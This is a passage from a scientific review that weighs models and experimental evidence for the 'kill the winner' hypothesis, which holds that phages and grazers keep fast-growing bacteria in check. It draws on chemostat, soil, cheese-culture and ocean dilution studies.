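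The evidence for the required trade-offs is mixed. All 20 *E. coli* mutants resistant to phage T4 competed less well than their parent strain. In two groups of marine cyanobacteria, only about half of the resistant strains showed any such disadvantage (11 of 22 in one study and 11 of 23 in the other). The second study also found that resistant mutants became easier for other phages to infect. Of 30 phages that had evolved to infect a new host, 28 did worse on the old one.

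Some of the 38 networks also came from evolution experiments in which researchers tested phages against bacteria from earlier or later stages. A nested pattern in these networks may result from types replacing one another over time, and those types may never have lived together.

### Eliminating the winner

Marantos and colleagues let the network assemble at random instead of building it in advance. In their simulation, new bacteria and phages keep entering a small patch of ocean, each arriving only once the community has settled. Each bacterial strain has a random growth rate. A new phage always infects whichever strain has no phage yet, and it infects each of the others with a fixed probability.

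Sometimes a slower strain replaced the fastest one. In every such case, a single phage infected both strains and the slower one was less susceptible. The slower strain harmed its rival through their shared enemy, an effect ecologists call apparent competition. The two strains could coexist under a narrow range of growth and infection rates. A wider range let the slower strain drive out the faster one, though the faster strain won in most cases.

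The basic model predicts that phages hold the fastest strain down but never remove it. These eliminations contradict that prediction, and chance played no part in them. Fast growers still entered the community more easily and lasted longer on average, but their advantage was less secure. A 5 per cent probability that a phage would infect an additional host was enough to help the slow growers considerably. Host overlap beyond that did not increase overall diversity, and the most strains coexisted when each phage had only one host.

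The one-to-one pattern also tended to return by itself. In about 90 per cent of the stable communities, each phage had one main host and was that host's main phage. The figure fell to about 80 per cent when nearly every phage could infect nearly every strain. Phages compete for hosts just as bacteria compete for nutrients, so two phages that rely on the same host rarely last together. The assumption of one phage per host is therefore a better approximation than the overlapping host ranges suggest, although it leaves out the eliminations.

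Mitarai, Marantos and Sneppen (2023) note in a later review, *Sustainable Diversity of Phage-Bacteria Systems*, that new strains in these simulations often became very common soon after they arrived, then declined as more competitors and phages appeared. Strains that made up about 10 per cent of the community or less kept their numbers for longer.

### Strains and species

A species can be very common even when phages control each of its strains separately, as Thingstad and colleagues argued for SAR11. If phages hold every strain at 10,000 cells per millilitre, a species with fifty strains has 500,000 cells per millilitre and a species with two has 20,000.

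Their 2014 model shows how a species comes to have many strains. The first phage limits the original strain, which leaves nutrients for a resistant mutant to grow on. A mutant phage then appears that can infect the resistant strain, leaving nutrients for the next resistant mutant. New phages keep some of their ability to infect older strains, so the network of phages and the strains they infect is nested. The process ends when too little nutrient remains to support another phage.

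In their two-species example, one species had a maximum growth rate of 1.0 per hour and lost 10 per cent of it with each step of resistance. The other had a maximum of 0.5 but lost only 5 per cent per step, and it was twice as good at taking up scarce phosphate. The second species ended up with 22 strains and 79 per cent of all cells, while the first had 6 strains. The second species' most heavily defended strains were also its most numerous. Losing less growth per step therefore helped it by allowing more strains, and strains that were harder to infect.

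This makes the abundance claim very hard to apply to species. In the model, each phage responds only to the number of cells it can infect, not to the total size of the species. We therefore cannot tell from a count of a very common species whether it has escaped its phages or consists of many strains that phages hold down. An outbreak might not be visible in the count either, because a phage that wiped out one of fifty equally common strains would reduce the species by only 2 per cent.

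The argument depends on phages being selective within a species. If one phage could infect all fifty strains equally well, it would hold the whole species at a single threshold, and splitting into strains would give no protection.

The model also offers an answer to the old puzzle of why laboratory cultures differ from natural waters. When biologists culture a phage with a susceptible host, resistant bacteria often take over quickly and phages become scarce, but natural waters contain many phages and many bacteria that they can infect. Thingstad and colleagues interpret these as early and late stages of the same arms race. Their single-species example has 1.65 phages per bacterium after the first resistant mutant spreads, and 58 at the end of the arms race. The increase fits their interpretation, but 58 is several times the five to ten that researchers usually find in natural water.

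### Grazers that eat phages

Grazers and phages do not act independently, because a grazer that swallows an infected cell also destroys the phages inside it. Miki and Yamamura (2005), in *Intraguild predation reduces bacterial species richness and loosens the viral loop*, call this "kill the killer of the winner". Their model divides each bacterial species into infected and uninfected cells, and grazers eat both. Grazers in the model can also eat free phages, but this makes little difference. Measurements suggest that grazers eat free phages at only 3 to 5 per cent of the rate at which they eat bacteria.

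The loss of infected cells weakens phage control because fewer infections produce new phages. Each phage population then needs more hosts to sustain itself, so each bacterial species settles at a higher number. Grazing still limits the total number of bacteria, so fewer species can coexist.

The effect of grazers eating infected cells depends on the latent period, the time between a cell's infection and its bursting. The number of species barely changed when the latent period was an hour or less. At six or twelve hours, grazers had more time to eat infected cells before they burst, and the number of species fell.

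A tenfold rise in the nutrient supply made the difference larger. Communities with short latent periods kept about the same number of species, but with a latent period of 24 hours the number dropped from 59 to 11, because the extra nutrients fed more grazers, which destroyed more phages. Larger predators that eat the grazers could increase the number of species. In one case with a latent period of ten minutes, doubling the grazers' death rate raised the number from 84 to 166.

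The fastest-growing species still had the most phages and the highest risk of infection. But the delay between infection and bursting made the steady state unstable, and the populations swung widely. Miki and Yamamura added a little immigration to keep species from disappearing, and they consider it essential to coexistence in their model.

### Cells that stick together

In all these models, phages and bacteria are well mixed. Mitarai and colleagues describe an experiment in which colonies of more than about 100,000 cells survived a phage attack and kept growing, while smaller ones did not. Phages infect the cells at the surface and seldom get past them, so a large colony can gain cells inside faster than it loses them at the surface. Larger colonies are therefore safer, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the abundance claim.

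A form of kill the winner can still operate at the edge of a community growing on a surface, where fast growers spread outwards and so meet the phages first. *Phage-mediated peripheral kill-the-winner facilitates the maintenance of costly antibiotic resistance* simulated such communities with two to ten strains. Phages increased diversity but not the number of surviving strains, because every strain had survivors in the sheltered centre with or without phages.

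### What depends on the assumptions

The growth claim holds up best, partly because losses have to match growth in any type that persists. Depending on the model, those losses may come steadily, in more frequent crashes, or from attacks by a larger number of phages. But this balance doesn't guarantee that the fastest grower persists, since a shared phage or a deep crash can remove it.

The diversity claim also requires mutation, gene exchange or immigration to keep supplying new strains wherever chance or deep population swings can eliminate existing ones. The number of types that coexist is very sensitive to details such as the latent period, so a realistic number is only weak evidence for the model.

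The least robust result is that a host's growth rate has no effect on its abundance. It assumes a steady state in which each host has its own phage and all the phages are equally effective. In the collapse model, fast growers are more common on average, while in a nested network their numbers depend on how much the phages differ. We therefore can't tell whether phages are holding down the fastest growers in a body of water from their abundance alone.

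## What have laboratory and industrial cultures shown?

Laboratory cultures support a central prediction of the model. When every bacterium in a vessel is vulnerable to the phage, extra food produces many more phages and hardly any more bacteria. But resistant mutants usually soon spread, and the extra food then goes to them instead. Phages can keep killing the remaining sensitive cells without visibly changing the total number of bacteria.

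### Coexistence in a chemostat

Much of this work uses *E. coli* in chemostats, which are vessels with a steady inflow and overflow, as in the basic equations. A typical vessel holds 30 millilitres at 37 °C, with glucose as the scarce nutrient. A pump replaces liquid at a fifth of the vessel's volume per hour, so the population has to double about every three and a half hours to avoid washing out. By the standard formulas, which the online *Phage-Bacterial Chemostat Calculator* sets out, bacteria without phages leave the same concentration of glucose in the vessel however much glucose the inflow contains. An inflow with five times the glucose should therefore support at least five times as many cells.

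Levin, Stewart and Chao (1977) grew *E. coli* with the lytic phage T2. The cultures reached a stable equilibrium, although a model using the rates they had estimated predicted swings that would grow until both populations died out. When they grew T2 with one sensitive and one resistant strain, all three coexisted, as the model predicted.

The first result suggests that real cultures have some protection missing from the equations. Igler (2022) reviews the candidates in *Phenotypic flux*. Some cells stick to the wall of the vessel, where phages reach them less easily. Others temporarily carry few of the surface molecules that phages attach to, despite being genetically identical to their neighbours. A few such survivors could restart the population after each crash. Igler also notes that experiments disagree on whether phages infect fast-growing cells more readily, less readily or equally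 well, so the model's assumption of a constant infection rate remains doubtful.

Chao, Levin and Stewart (1977), in *A Complex Community in a Simple Habitat*, found that *E. coli* and the phage T7 could coexist in two states. In one, all the bacteria were sensitive to the phage, which kept them too scarce to use up the glucose. In the other, most of the bacteria were resistant and little glucose was left.

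The second state could support three types of bacteria and two types of phage on a single food. The original phage infected only the original bacteria, while a mutant phage could also infect the first resistant type. The second resistant type was immune to both phages. This is a small version of the nested network described earlier, and it met some of the nested model's conditions. Chao and colleagues found that without phages, the original bacteria had a marked advantage over both resistant types. The original phage also outcompeted the mutant phage on the original host.

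The model also requires the first resistant type to grow faster than the second, because the mutant phage still kills the first. The experimenters detected no difference in growth rate. The difference may have been too small to measure, or a refuge may have kept the more vulnerable type alive. The experiment involved three types of bacteria, far fewer than the hundred or so that modellers have derived for seawater.

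### Who gets the extra food?

The two states should respond differently to an increase in the food supply. Brendan Bohannan and Richard Lenski tested this by growing *E. coli* with the phage T4 in chemostats supplied with glucose at 0.1 or 0.5 milligrams per litre. Their 1999 paper, *Effect of prey heterogeneity on the response of a model food chain*, reports that when all the bacteria were sensitive to the phage, extra glucose raised the density of phages strongly and that of bacteria only marginally. When some of the bacteria were resistant, the total number of bacteria rose strongly, but all of the increase was in the resistant ones. The density of sensitive bacteria stayed the same, and the phages did not increase significantly.

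Both results match the steady-state formulas. Where phages limit the number of cells, extra glucose makes the cells grow faster, which supports more phages. Resistant bacteria prevent this by consuming glucose down to the same concentration however much flows in, so the sensitive strain grows no faster.

The vessels with only sensitive bacteria are good evidence for the growth claim, since the same strain supported more phages when it grew faster. But this evidence comes from one strain under different conditions, and the claim is mostly about fast and slow types living together.

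In *The Relative Importance of Competition and Predation Varies with Productivity*, Bohannan and Lenski (2000) did put two vulnerable types together, exposing a fully sensitive strain and a partly resistant one to the phage T2. At low glucose, the partly resistant strain declined because competition for food mattered more than phages. At high glucose, the sensitive strain declined instead.

Models with a shared enemy predict this reversal, in which the better-defended type feeds the phages that kill its rival. At high glucose, the phage pushed the better competitor towards extinction, although no strain died out during the experiment and some declined more slowly than the theory predicted. Richer conditions therefore made phages more important without making them better at preserving both types.

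### Resistance as the winner's way out

A single mutation can make some descendants of a fast-growing strain resistant to phages. The phages then give those descendants an advantage by killing their susceptible relatives. Perry, Barrick and Bohannan (2015), in *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, followed this process for 30 days in seven chemostats of *E. coli* and the phage T3, and found the same sequence of events in all seven.

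First, bacteria appeared that lacked the outer part of a sugar-bearing surface molecule. The phage needs that part to attach. Every resistant strain the team sequenced had a mutation in the same gene. Next, a mutant phage appeared that could infect both these bacteria and the original ones. In each vessel, its tail fibre, the part that touches the cell, had changed at the same position. Finally, bacteria appeared that neither phage could infect, and the phages did not overcome this second resistance.

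Perry and colleagues think the bacteria evolved the last successful defence because resistance was easier to evolve than a way around it. Many different mutations can make a bacterium resistant by breaking an enzyme, but few give a phage the new shape it needs to fit the altered surface. However, a phage of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* keeps evolving ways around its host's defences through many rounds in laboratory culture.

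Selection also favored resistance mutations that slowed growth relatively little. An earlier screen had found nine genes for building the surface molecule, and disabling any one of them could make the bacteria resistant to the closely related phage T7. In the chemostats, first-round resistance always involved the same one of these genes. Disabling any of the others would have made the molecule shorter, and shorter versions tend to slow growth more because they interfere with the proteins that take up food.

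In *Linking genetic change to community evolution*, a review of such experiments, Bohannan and Lenski (2000) argue that the effects of a resistance mutation depend on how complete the resistance is, how much it reduces the mutant's ability to compete and whether phages can evolve around it. These details determine whether the mutant can spread and what then happens to the sensitive bacteria and the phages. Resistance can also affect the chemistry of the water. Lennon and Martiny (2008) found that viruses' influence on nutrient cycling faded at about the time resistant hosts appeared.

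Resistance is consistent with the kill-the-winner model, which predicts that a slower-growing, resistant type will become common. But resistance limits how long phages can suppress a whole lineage, because the sensitive strain may stay scarce while its resistant descendants fill the vessel.

### Cycles that the total count hides

A population that contains both sensitive and resistant members can look as though it has no enemies. Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, first saw this in chemostats of single-celled algae and rotifers, tiny animals that eat them. In some runs, the number of rotifers rose and fell repeatedly while the number of algae hardly changed. On a graph, the two would have seemed barely related, although the rotifers had nothing else to eat.

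The team suspected that well-defended algae were increasing whenever vulnerable ones declined, but they had not counted the two kinds separately. Two members, Bohannan and Lenski, had bacterial cultures in which this was possible. They had started two runs with T4 and sensitive *E. coli*, and both populations went through one or two large cycles. After about 75 hours they added a resistant strain with a harmless genetic marker, an inability to grow on the sugar arabinose, which let them count each strain separately.

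From then on, the total number of bacteria stayed level, within measurement error, but the number of phages kept rising and falling over a 100,000-fold range. In one run, the sensitive cells had become too rare for their swings to visibly affect the total. In the other, the sensitive cells increased greatly while phages were scarce, and the resistant cells declined by almost the same number. In two further runs, where resistant mutants arose on their own, the total also levelled off and the phage cycles became longer.

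Yoshida and colleagues worked out that such hidden cycles require an enemy and a vulnerable type that are prone to cycling on their own, and a defence that works well but handicaps the resistant type only slightly. In their model, halving this small handicap roughly halves the enemy's average numbers, much as in the kill-the-winner equations.

This is a serious problem for field ecologists, who often estimate how strongly one species affects another from how their numbers change together. In these vessels, that method would have missed an enemy that was killing most of the sensitive cells in every outbreak. The number of bacteria of one species in a lake can stay level whether phages are killing many of them or there are no phages, so a level count doesn't show whether phages control the species. In the T4 cultures, the relationship became clear only when the team compared the number of phages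 with the share of bacteria that were sensitive.

Adding or removing enemies can also give misleading estimates of their effect. In the team's simulations, keeping predator numbers slightly higher or lower could cause one type of prey to replace the other entirely, which changed the prey total far more than the predator's direct effect would have. A single addition or removal gave better estimates if predator and prey reproduced at similar speeds. In that case, evolution rarely changed the initial response by much more than a factor of two.

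### What happened in soil

Soil is less uniform than a stirred vessel, and phages move through it less easily. Gómez, Bennie and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil*, put *Pseudomonas fluorescens* into 24 dishes, each with 30 grams of compost. They added a phage to half the dishes. Half the dishes with phage and half of those without also received a solution of sugars, organic acids and amino acids that imitated what plant roots release. The team sampled the dishes every five days for 20 days.

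Phages cut the number of bacteria about tenfold in soil with the added nutrients but had no net effect in soil without them. As in the chemostat experiments, phages had more effect where there was more food. But the phages did much worse in the enriched soil, and in four of the six dishes they died out.

The likely reason is that far more of the bacteria in the enriched soil could resist the phages living alongside them. Bacteria in denser populations meet more phages, so resistance benefits them more, and it may handicap them less when food is plentiful. Gómez and colleagues conclude that phages in rich soil may suppress bacteria strongly at first and then lose much of their influence.

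Some details do not fit this account neatly. Only about 2 per cent of the bacteria resisted the original phage, so a phage that had kept or regained its original abilities could have infected nearly all of them. The team found the phages' failure very surprising and suggested that too few were left to produce the right mutants. The bacteria also remained scarcer after the phages were gone. Gómez and colleagues attributed this to slow recovery, though resistance that slows growth could have contributed.

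The researchers also studied wild soil communities and found that bacteria from soil planted with 18 grassland species resisted phages more often than bacteria from bare soil. Phages from the two soils were about equally infective. These results fit the experiment but are weaker evidence, because the planted soil may have favoured species that happened to be resistant.

The compost dishes started with a single strain, so they cannot show whether phages would have suppressed a fast-growing type more than a slow-growing one. The lack of a net effect in the poorer soil is also ambiguous. Phages persisted there, so they must have been infecting some cells, and other bacteria may have grown on the food those cells left behind.

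### Fast growth at the edge of a colony

The simulations described earlier suggest that phages can hold back fast growers at the edge of a colony. Most growth takes place there, because the colony uses up the food beneath it.

*Phage-mediated peripheral kill-the-winner facilitates the maintenance of costly antibiotic resistance* also tested this on real colonies, using strains of *E. coli* that were all susceptible to the phage T6. Some had antibiotic resistance, which slowed their growth. The researchers mixed equal numbers of cells from a fast strain and an antibiotic-resistant one, placed a one-microlitre drop of the mixture on nutrient agar without antibiotics, and added phages six hours later. The strains glowed in different colours, so the researchers could see under a microscope how much of the colony each occupied after ten days.

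Without phages, the antibiotic-resistant strains ended up with less than 0.7 per cent of the colony's area. With phages, the tetracycline-resistant strain's share was nearly ten times larger. This strain also covered more area in absolute terms, even though the whole colony was smaller. The phages produced about as many offspring in this strain as in the fast one, and took about as long to do so, so a difference in susceptibility probably doesn't explain the result.

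A tenfold gain from such a low starting point still leaves the slow strain with only a few per cent of the colony. A streptomycin-resistant strain, which grew even more slowly, did not benefit. Phages reduced the advantage of fast growth here, but most of it remained.

The effect was easier to see in a third experiment. Every cell in the colony at the start carried chloramphenicol resistance on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA. This plasmid slowed growth, and cells could lose it when they divided. After ten days, cells that still had the plasmid covered 67 per cent of the area without phages and 94 per cent with them. The faster-growing cells that had lost the plasmid spread much less when phages were killing cells at the colony's edge.

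The study's main weakness is how the researchers chose their colonies. They grew ten for each treatment and analysed five, picked at random from those in which they had detected no phage-resistant mutants. Such mutants typically appeared in one to three of the ten. Excluding those colonies isolates the effect of position, but it also removes the winner's usual means of escape. The study used one species and one phage, added once. The accompanying simulations give the explanation only limited support, because they represent phages as a rule that removes cells from the edge at random. They show that killing at the edge would favour slow growers, but not that phages kill there.

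### Phage attack in cheese-making

Cheesemakers depend on starter cultures, bacteria that turn the lactose in milk into lactic acid. Phages have long been a problem because if they kill the starter culture, the milk acidifies slowly or not at all. *Functional strain redundancy and persistent phage infection in Swiss hard cheese* distinguishes defined starters, which manufacturers assemble from selected strains, from undefined ones, which have been passed from batch to batch for many generations.

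A defined starter gives predictable results, but it may contain only a few strains. When nearly all the bacteria in a vat are the same, a phage that can infect one of them can infect the rest, much as one flaw can expose every computer that runs the same program. A vat also holds far more bacteria than a phage needs to spread, and the factory refills it with the same strains every day.

Cheesemakers commonly guard against phages by rotating between starter strains that are vulnerable to different phages. The phages that multiplied in one batch then have no suitable host in the next, and cleaning and decay reduce their numbers before the first starter returns. Rotation stops working if a phage can infect several of the starters, or if enough phages survive in the building until their host comes back.

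Undefined starters seem to achieve something similar without rotation. A review, *Functional implications of the microbial community structure of undefined mesophilic starter cultures*, notes that people generally consider them more stable than defined ones, although researchers knew little about how stable their composition was. Erkus, de Jager and colleagues (2013), in *Multifactorial diversity sustains microbial community stability*, examined an undefined starter with a long history of use. They found eight genetic lineages, each containing strains that differed in their sensitivity to phages. They interpret kill the winner as operating among these strains. A phage can destroy the most successful strain of a lineage while related strains survive, so the culture keeps the lineage and its contribution to the cheese.

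Their evidence was mainly the pattern of sensitivity. Spus, Wardhana and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in *Lytic bacteriophages affect the population dynamics of multi-strain microbial communities* (2023). They mixed 24 strains from the same starter, representing all eight lineages, and moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh milk daily for 81 days, or about 538 generations. They added three kinds of phage to two of the four cultures at the start.

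Without phages, two closely related lineages, which the team could not tell apart in its counts, together grew from about half of the culture to 97 per cent in one replicate and 98 per cent in the other. In both cultures with phages, they had fallen below 1 per cent by generation 139. The design made this outcome likely, since the three phages could infect ten of the pair's eleven strains and only one of the other thirteen. The result confirms that removing the winning pair makes room for other lineages, but the phages had little opportunity to attack anything else.

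The two cultures with phages then diverged. In one, the former winners recovered to 13 per cent by generation 272 and 86.5 per cent by the end, probably through strains or mutants that the phages could not infect, which left that culture almost as lopsided as the ones without phages. In the other, the former winners remained very rare, and a different lineage that can also break down milk protein became the most common. By then, phages were hard to detect in either culture, and liquid from the final samples killed none of the 24 original strains. The former winners in the second culture therefore stayed rare long after the outbreak that had removed them.

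## In nature, which microbes do viruses and grazers kill most?

In the cheese experiment, researchers knew in advance which strains each phage could infect, but they lack this information at sea. Their measurements there suggest that faster-growing bacteria tend to lose a larger share of their cells to enemies, with many exceptions. Abundance is a much weaker predictor of risk. Two of the most abundant groups in the ocean usually have few infected cells, although one of them has also crashed within days while phages were spreading through it.

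### Thinning out the enemies

Bacteria that die in the sea leave little to count, because grazers digest them and phages burst them. Researchers therefore estimate deaths indirectly through dilution experiments, in which they expose bacteria to fewer grazers and phages and measure how much faster the bacteria increase.

The experimenters pass seawater through a filter with pores of about 0.2 micrometres, which holds back bacteria and grazers but lets most viruses through. They then mix the filtered water with untreated seawater in several proportions. In a bottle with one part untreated water to three parts filtered, bacteria and grazers are at a quarter of their natural density, so each bacterium meets a quarter as many grazers but should divide as fast as before. A second set of bottles uses water from a much finer filter that also removes viruses, so dilution reduces the bacteria's encounters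 with both viruses and grazers.

After 12 or 24 hours, the experimenters count the cells and sequence a marker gene to estimate how many belong to each type. Suppose a type would grow at 1.0 per day without enemies and loses 0.8 per day to them in natural water. Its net growth should be 0.2 per day in untreated water and 0.8 per day at quarter strength. When net growth is plotted against the share of untreated water, the steepness of a straight line through the points is the loss rate, and the line's value at a share of zero is the growth rate without enemies. The difference in steepness between the two sets of bottles is an estimate of killing by viruses.

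### Do the fastest growers lose most?

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes*, ran six of these experiments in coastal waters of the East China Sea. In all six, microbe types that grew faster without enemies tended to be less resistant to grazers and viruses combined. The correlation was −0.47 or stronger each time, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. With grazers alone, the relationship was statistically significant in only four experiments.

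Some types grew better in bottles with more enemies, probably because the enemies were removing their competitors. Bottles with more grazers and viruses also ended up with more detectable types, in more even proportions. More grazers alone raised the number of types but did not make the proportions more even. This is some of the most direct field evidence that enemies maintain diversity. However, 12 hours is long enough for competition to make a type too rare to detect, but hardly long enough to eliminate it.

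Faster growth was consistently linked to higher losses, but the difference was small. Across the six experiments, a type that grew 0.1 per hour faster lost only about 0.014 per hour more to grazers and viruses combined. In the steady state of the kill-the-winner model, those two figures would be equal. The bacteria in the bottles were increasing, so they were not in a steady state, and random errors in the growth rates would also make the link look weaker. Even so, grazers and viruses seem to have reduced the fast growers' advantage without eliminating it.

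Shared measurement error could also make the link look stronger than it is. For viruses and grazers combined, Yang and colleagues took each type's growth rate and loss rate from the same fitted line. A miscount that makes the line too steep usually raises both rates, so they can appear related when they are not. The team checked for this by shuffling the resistance values while keeping the growth rates fixed, but shuffling would also break up the shared errors, so the check may not rule them out. For grazers alone, the growth and loss rates came from different sets of bottles, which may partly explain why the relationship looked weaker.

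The method can also miss slow-acting phages, because a newly infected cell is still counted until it bursts. In culture, SAR11 phages take 16 to 22 hours to burst their hosts, according to *Low activity of lytic pelagiphages in coastal marine waters*, whereas a phage of another marine bacterium takes six. Yang and colleagues incubated their bottles for only 12 hours. If slow-growing hosts generally have slow phages, such short experiments underestimate how often slow growers die.

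Connors and colleagues ran 25 experiments over two summers off the Antarctic Peninsula, leaving their bottles for 24 hours, and found a less regular pattern. Phages killed the most bacteria just after phytoplankton blooms, which release organic carbon that bacteria feed on. *Marinomonas*, with a predicted doubling time of 1.6 hours, was among the bacteria they killed most. Grazers caused heavy losses of another fast grower, *Sulfitobacter*, in early summer, and caused most of the losses in late summer. But many bacteria with predicted doubling times under five hours had only moderate losses. Connors and colleagues call this pattern "kill select winners".

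They suggest that a type may have to be both fast-growing and fairly abundant before phages kill it in large numbers. That could explain why some fast growers escaped, but not why *Pelagibacter*, a member of SAR11, had heavy losses despite a predicted doubling time of nine hours. *Pelagibacter* was also one of the most common bacteria in the samples, so its losses fit the claim about abundance better than the claim about growth.

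These growth rates are predictions from patterns in bacterial genes. They estimate a bacterium's maximum growth rate, not corrected for temperature, and Connors and colleagues use them only to rank types. A bacterium that can double in 1.6 hours may hardly be growing in water near freezing if it is short of food, so some of the "winners" that escaped may not have been growing fast at the time.

The team's method of summarising losses is also a problem. For each type, they averaged the experiments in which enemies appeared to reduce its growth separately from those with the opposite result. A type whose results vary widely can therefore look heavily attacked even if its average loss over all 25 experiments is small.

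Both teams estimated viral killing by subtraction, which assumes that grazers and viruses act independently. But grazers also eat infected cells, as in Miki and Yamamura's model, so more of those cells survive long enough to burst in bottles with fewer grazers. Yang and colleagues used this method and found that growth was more closely tied to viral losses than to grazing losses in five of their six experiments, but they warn that the method may not be valid. *Disentangling niche competition from grazing mortality in phytoplankton dilution experiments* deals with another risk, that of mistaking competition for grazing. Cells in less diluted water share their nutrients with more competitors, and if that slows their growth, the effect looks like grazing.

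### Can grazers single out a winner?

Some biologists doubt that grazers are selective enough to kill winners. Flynn, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *‘Boom‐and‐busted’ dynamics of phytoplankton–virus interactions explain the paradox of the plankton*, argue that kill the winner may work in theory but has little support in practice, because grazers invariably eat a wide range of prey. Most grazers do favour medium-sized bacteria, according to *Use of stable isotope-labelled cells to identify active grazers of picocyanobacteria*. But a grazer that eats everything in a size range cannot hold back the best competitor in that range unless that competitor is easier to catch or digest.

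The objection matters less for Thingstad's version of the hypothesis, which relies mainly on phages to single out the winners. Flynn and colleagues' own alternative works in much the same way. They simulated three kinds of phytoplankton and a grazer that had no preference among them. Two kinds grew fast and each had its own virus, while the third grew 10 per cent more slowly and had none. The slow grower died out when the simulation had no viruses, but adding them left room for it, because a fast grower would bloom, collapse and then stay rare for a long time while the viruses from its bloom prevented another.

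The objection may be too strong even for grazers. *Coexisting picoplankton experience different relative grazing pressures across an ocean productivity gradient* (Landry, Stukel and colleagues, 2023) combines 103 experiments from eight cruises in the California Current between 2006 and 2017. The table gives the average daily rates for three groups of small cells in the least and most productive water.

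| Group | Growth, poor water | Loss to grazers, poor water | Growth, rich water | Loss to grazers, rich water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-photosynthetic bacteria | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| *Synechococcus* (photosynthetic bacteria) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Very small algae | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The group that grew fastest also lost most to grazers. This was *Synechococcus* in nutrient-poor water and the non-photosynthetic bacteria in nutrient-rich water. If the ratio between the two groups' losses had stayed the same as in nutrient-poor water, *Synechococcus* would have declined by 86 per cent a day in nutrient-rich water.

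In poor water, non-photosynthetic bacteria outnumbered *Synechococcus* by almost 50 to one, yet each of their cells had less than half the risk of being eaten. In this comparison, risk rose with growth rate rather than abundance.

Part of the match between growth and losses is arithmetic, as in the basic model. The measurements also show that grazers caused most of the losses. Across the experiments, they ate about as many bacteria as were produced, and 87 per cent of the small algae.

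Landry and colleagues aren't sure why grazers came to eat the faster-growing group more heavily. They rejected cell size as the main reason because the groups' relative sizes changed too little. The mix of grazers or their preferences may have changed. Nutrient-rich water may also favour bacteria that give up defences to grow faster, in which case grazers would kill more of the fast growers even without preferring them.

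However, non-photosynthetic bacteria are a huge group, and the averages do not show whether grazers hold back the fastest-growing species within it. Yang and colleagues' grazer-only results suggest that they sometimes do. The field evidence moderately supports the growth claim. Growth rate seems to predict losses reasonably well across many types, but poorly for any single species.

### The most common bacteria in the sea

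SAR11, a group of bacteria that usually grows slowly, is an obvious test of the abundance claim. *Functional unknomics of the SAR11 clade reveal hidden genetic potential* (Nishino, Tominaga and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAR11 makes up about a quarter of the bacteria in the sunlit ocean. Biologists once explained its success by supposing that it was a defence specialist that phages seldom killed.

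The discovery of SAR11 phages cast doubt on this explanation. Zhao, Temperton and colleagues reported in *Abundant SAR11 viruses in the ocean* (2013) that the phages' genes were very common in samples of marine viruses. Våge, Storesund and Thingstad replied in *SAR11 viruses and defensive host strains* (2013) that well-defended hosts could also have abundant phages. Counting phages could not settle the argument, because two hosts with equally many phages can face different risks.

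Early evidence suggested that the phages were infecting few SAR11 cells. *Low activity of lytic pelagiphages in coastal marine waters* compared phage RNA per host cell, which indicates how active an infection is. SAR11 had only about a tenth as much as two other groups of marine bacteria.

Brüwer, Sidhu and colleagues (2024), in *Globally occurring pelagiphage infections create ribosome-deprived cells*, counted infected cells under the microscope, using fluorescent probes that bind to the genes of three common SAR11 phages. They examined 67 samples taken over 133 days in the spring of 2020 at Helgoland, a German island in the North Sea. They found hardly any infected cells for most of that time, but infections peaked twice during the phytoplankton bloom, at 9 per cent and then 19 per cent of SAR11 cells.

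Around the time of these peaks, SAR11 declined by about 90 per cent in five days, even though its cells were dividing nearly twice a day. Together, these figures imply that about four-fifths of the cells disappeared each day. *In situ cell division and mortality rates* (Brüwer, Orellana and colleagues, 2023) estimated such division rates from the share of cells visibly dividing.

An infected share of 19 per cent is too small to explain the crash if infected cells take most of a day to burst, as they do in culture. Some of the unexplained deaths may come from what Brüwer and colleagues call zombies, infected cells with no detectable ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. The team counted zombies separately, and they peaked at 14 per cent of all cells in the water, not just of SAR11. The probes also covered only three phages, and grazers were presumably eating SAR11 too. Viruses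 probably caused much of the crash, since other common bacteria did not decline in the same way, but the counts do not show that viruses caused all of it.

Infection was much rarer in samples from ocean cruises. An average of 1.3 per cent of SAR11 cells were infected in the Pacific, 2.9 per cent in the Atlantic and 3.3 per cent in the Southern Ocean. These averages leave out zombies, which made up 2.5 to 5.1 per cent of all cells, so the true share of infected SAR11 could be several times higher.

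Across all the samples, infection was more common where more SAR11 cells were dividing. This is useful support for the growth claim because it compares SAR11 populations with each other rather than with species that differ in many other ways. Density may also have mattered. Brüwer and colleagues think SAR11 reached a critical density at Helgoland and phages then reduced its numbers.

It is still unclear how SAR11 remains so common when its genomes contain few known defences against viruses. Its abundance may protect it. Nishino and colleagues describe the "king of the mountain" hypothesis, in which members of a very large population exchange genes so often that some always have surface proteins that phages cannot attach to.

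Another possibility is that most SAR11 cells are resistant and phages live on a small susceptible minority. Warwick-Dugdale, Tian and colleagues point out in *Long-read powered viral metagenomics in the oligotrophic Sargasso Sea* (2024) that even a small minority of such a large population could sustain many phages. The susceptible cells would need some advantage over the resistant ones, as in the chemostat experiments. The team also found that known SAR11 phages were poorly represented in their samples, so these phages may not be equally common everywhere.

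### Few infections in the open ocean

*Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, outnumbers all other photosynthetic organisms across much of the open ocean. For *A single-cell polony method reveals low levels of infected Prochlorococcus* (2020), Mruwat, Carlson and colleagues sampled North Pacific water every four hours for about a week, sorted thousands of *Prochlorococcus* cells and tested each for phage DNA. Phages had infected only 0.35 to 1.6 per cent of the cells at any one time, and the team estimated that phages killed 0.35 to 4.8 per cent of them a day.

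Yet phages outnumbered *Prochlorococcus* by two to four times, so most encounters must have failed to produce an infection. Some cells were probably resistant, and some phages had probably lost their ability to infect.

*Prochlorococcus* divides regularly while its numbers stay fairly level, so something must remove most of the new cells. Grazers are the most likely cause. In the California Current, Landry and colleagues measured grazing losses of 0.34 to 0.38 per day, many times the highest estimate of losses to viruses in the North Pacific study.

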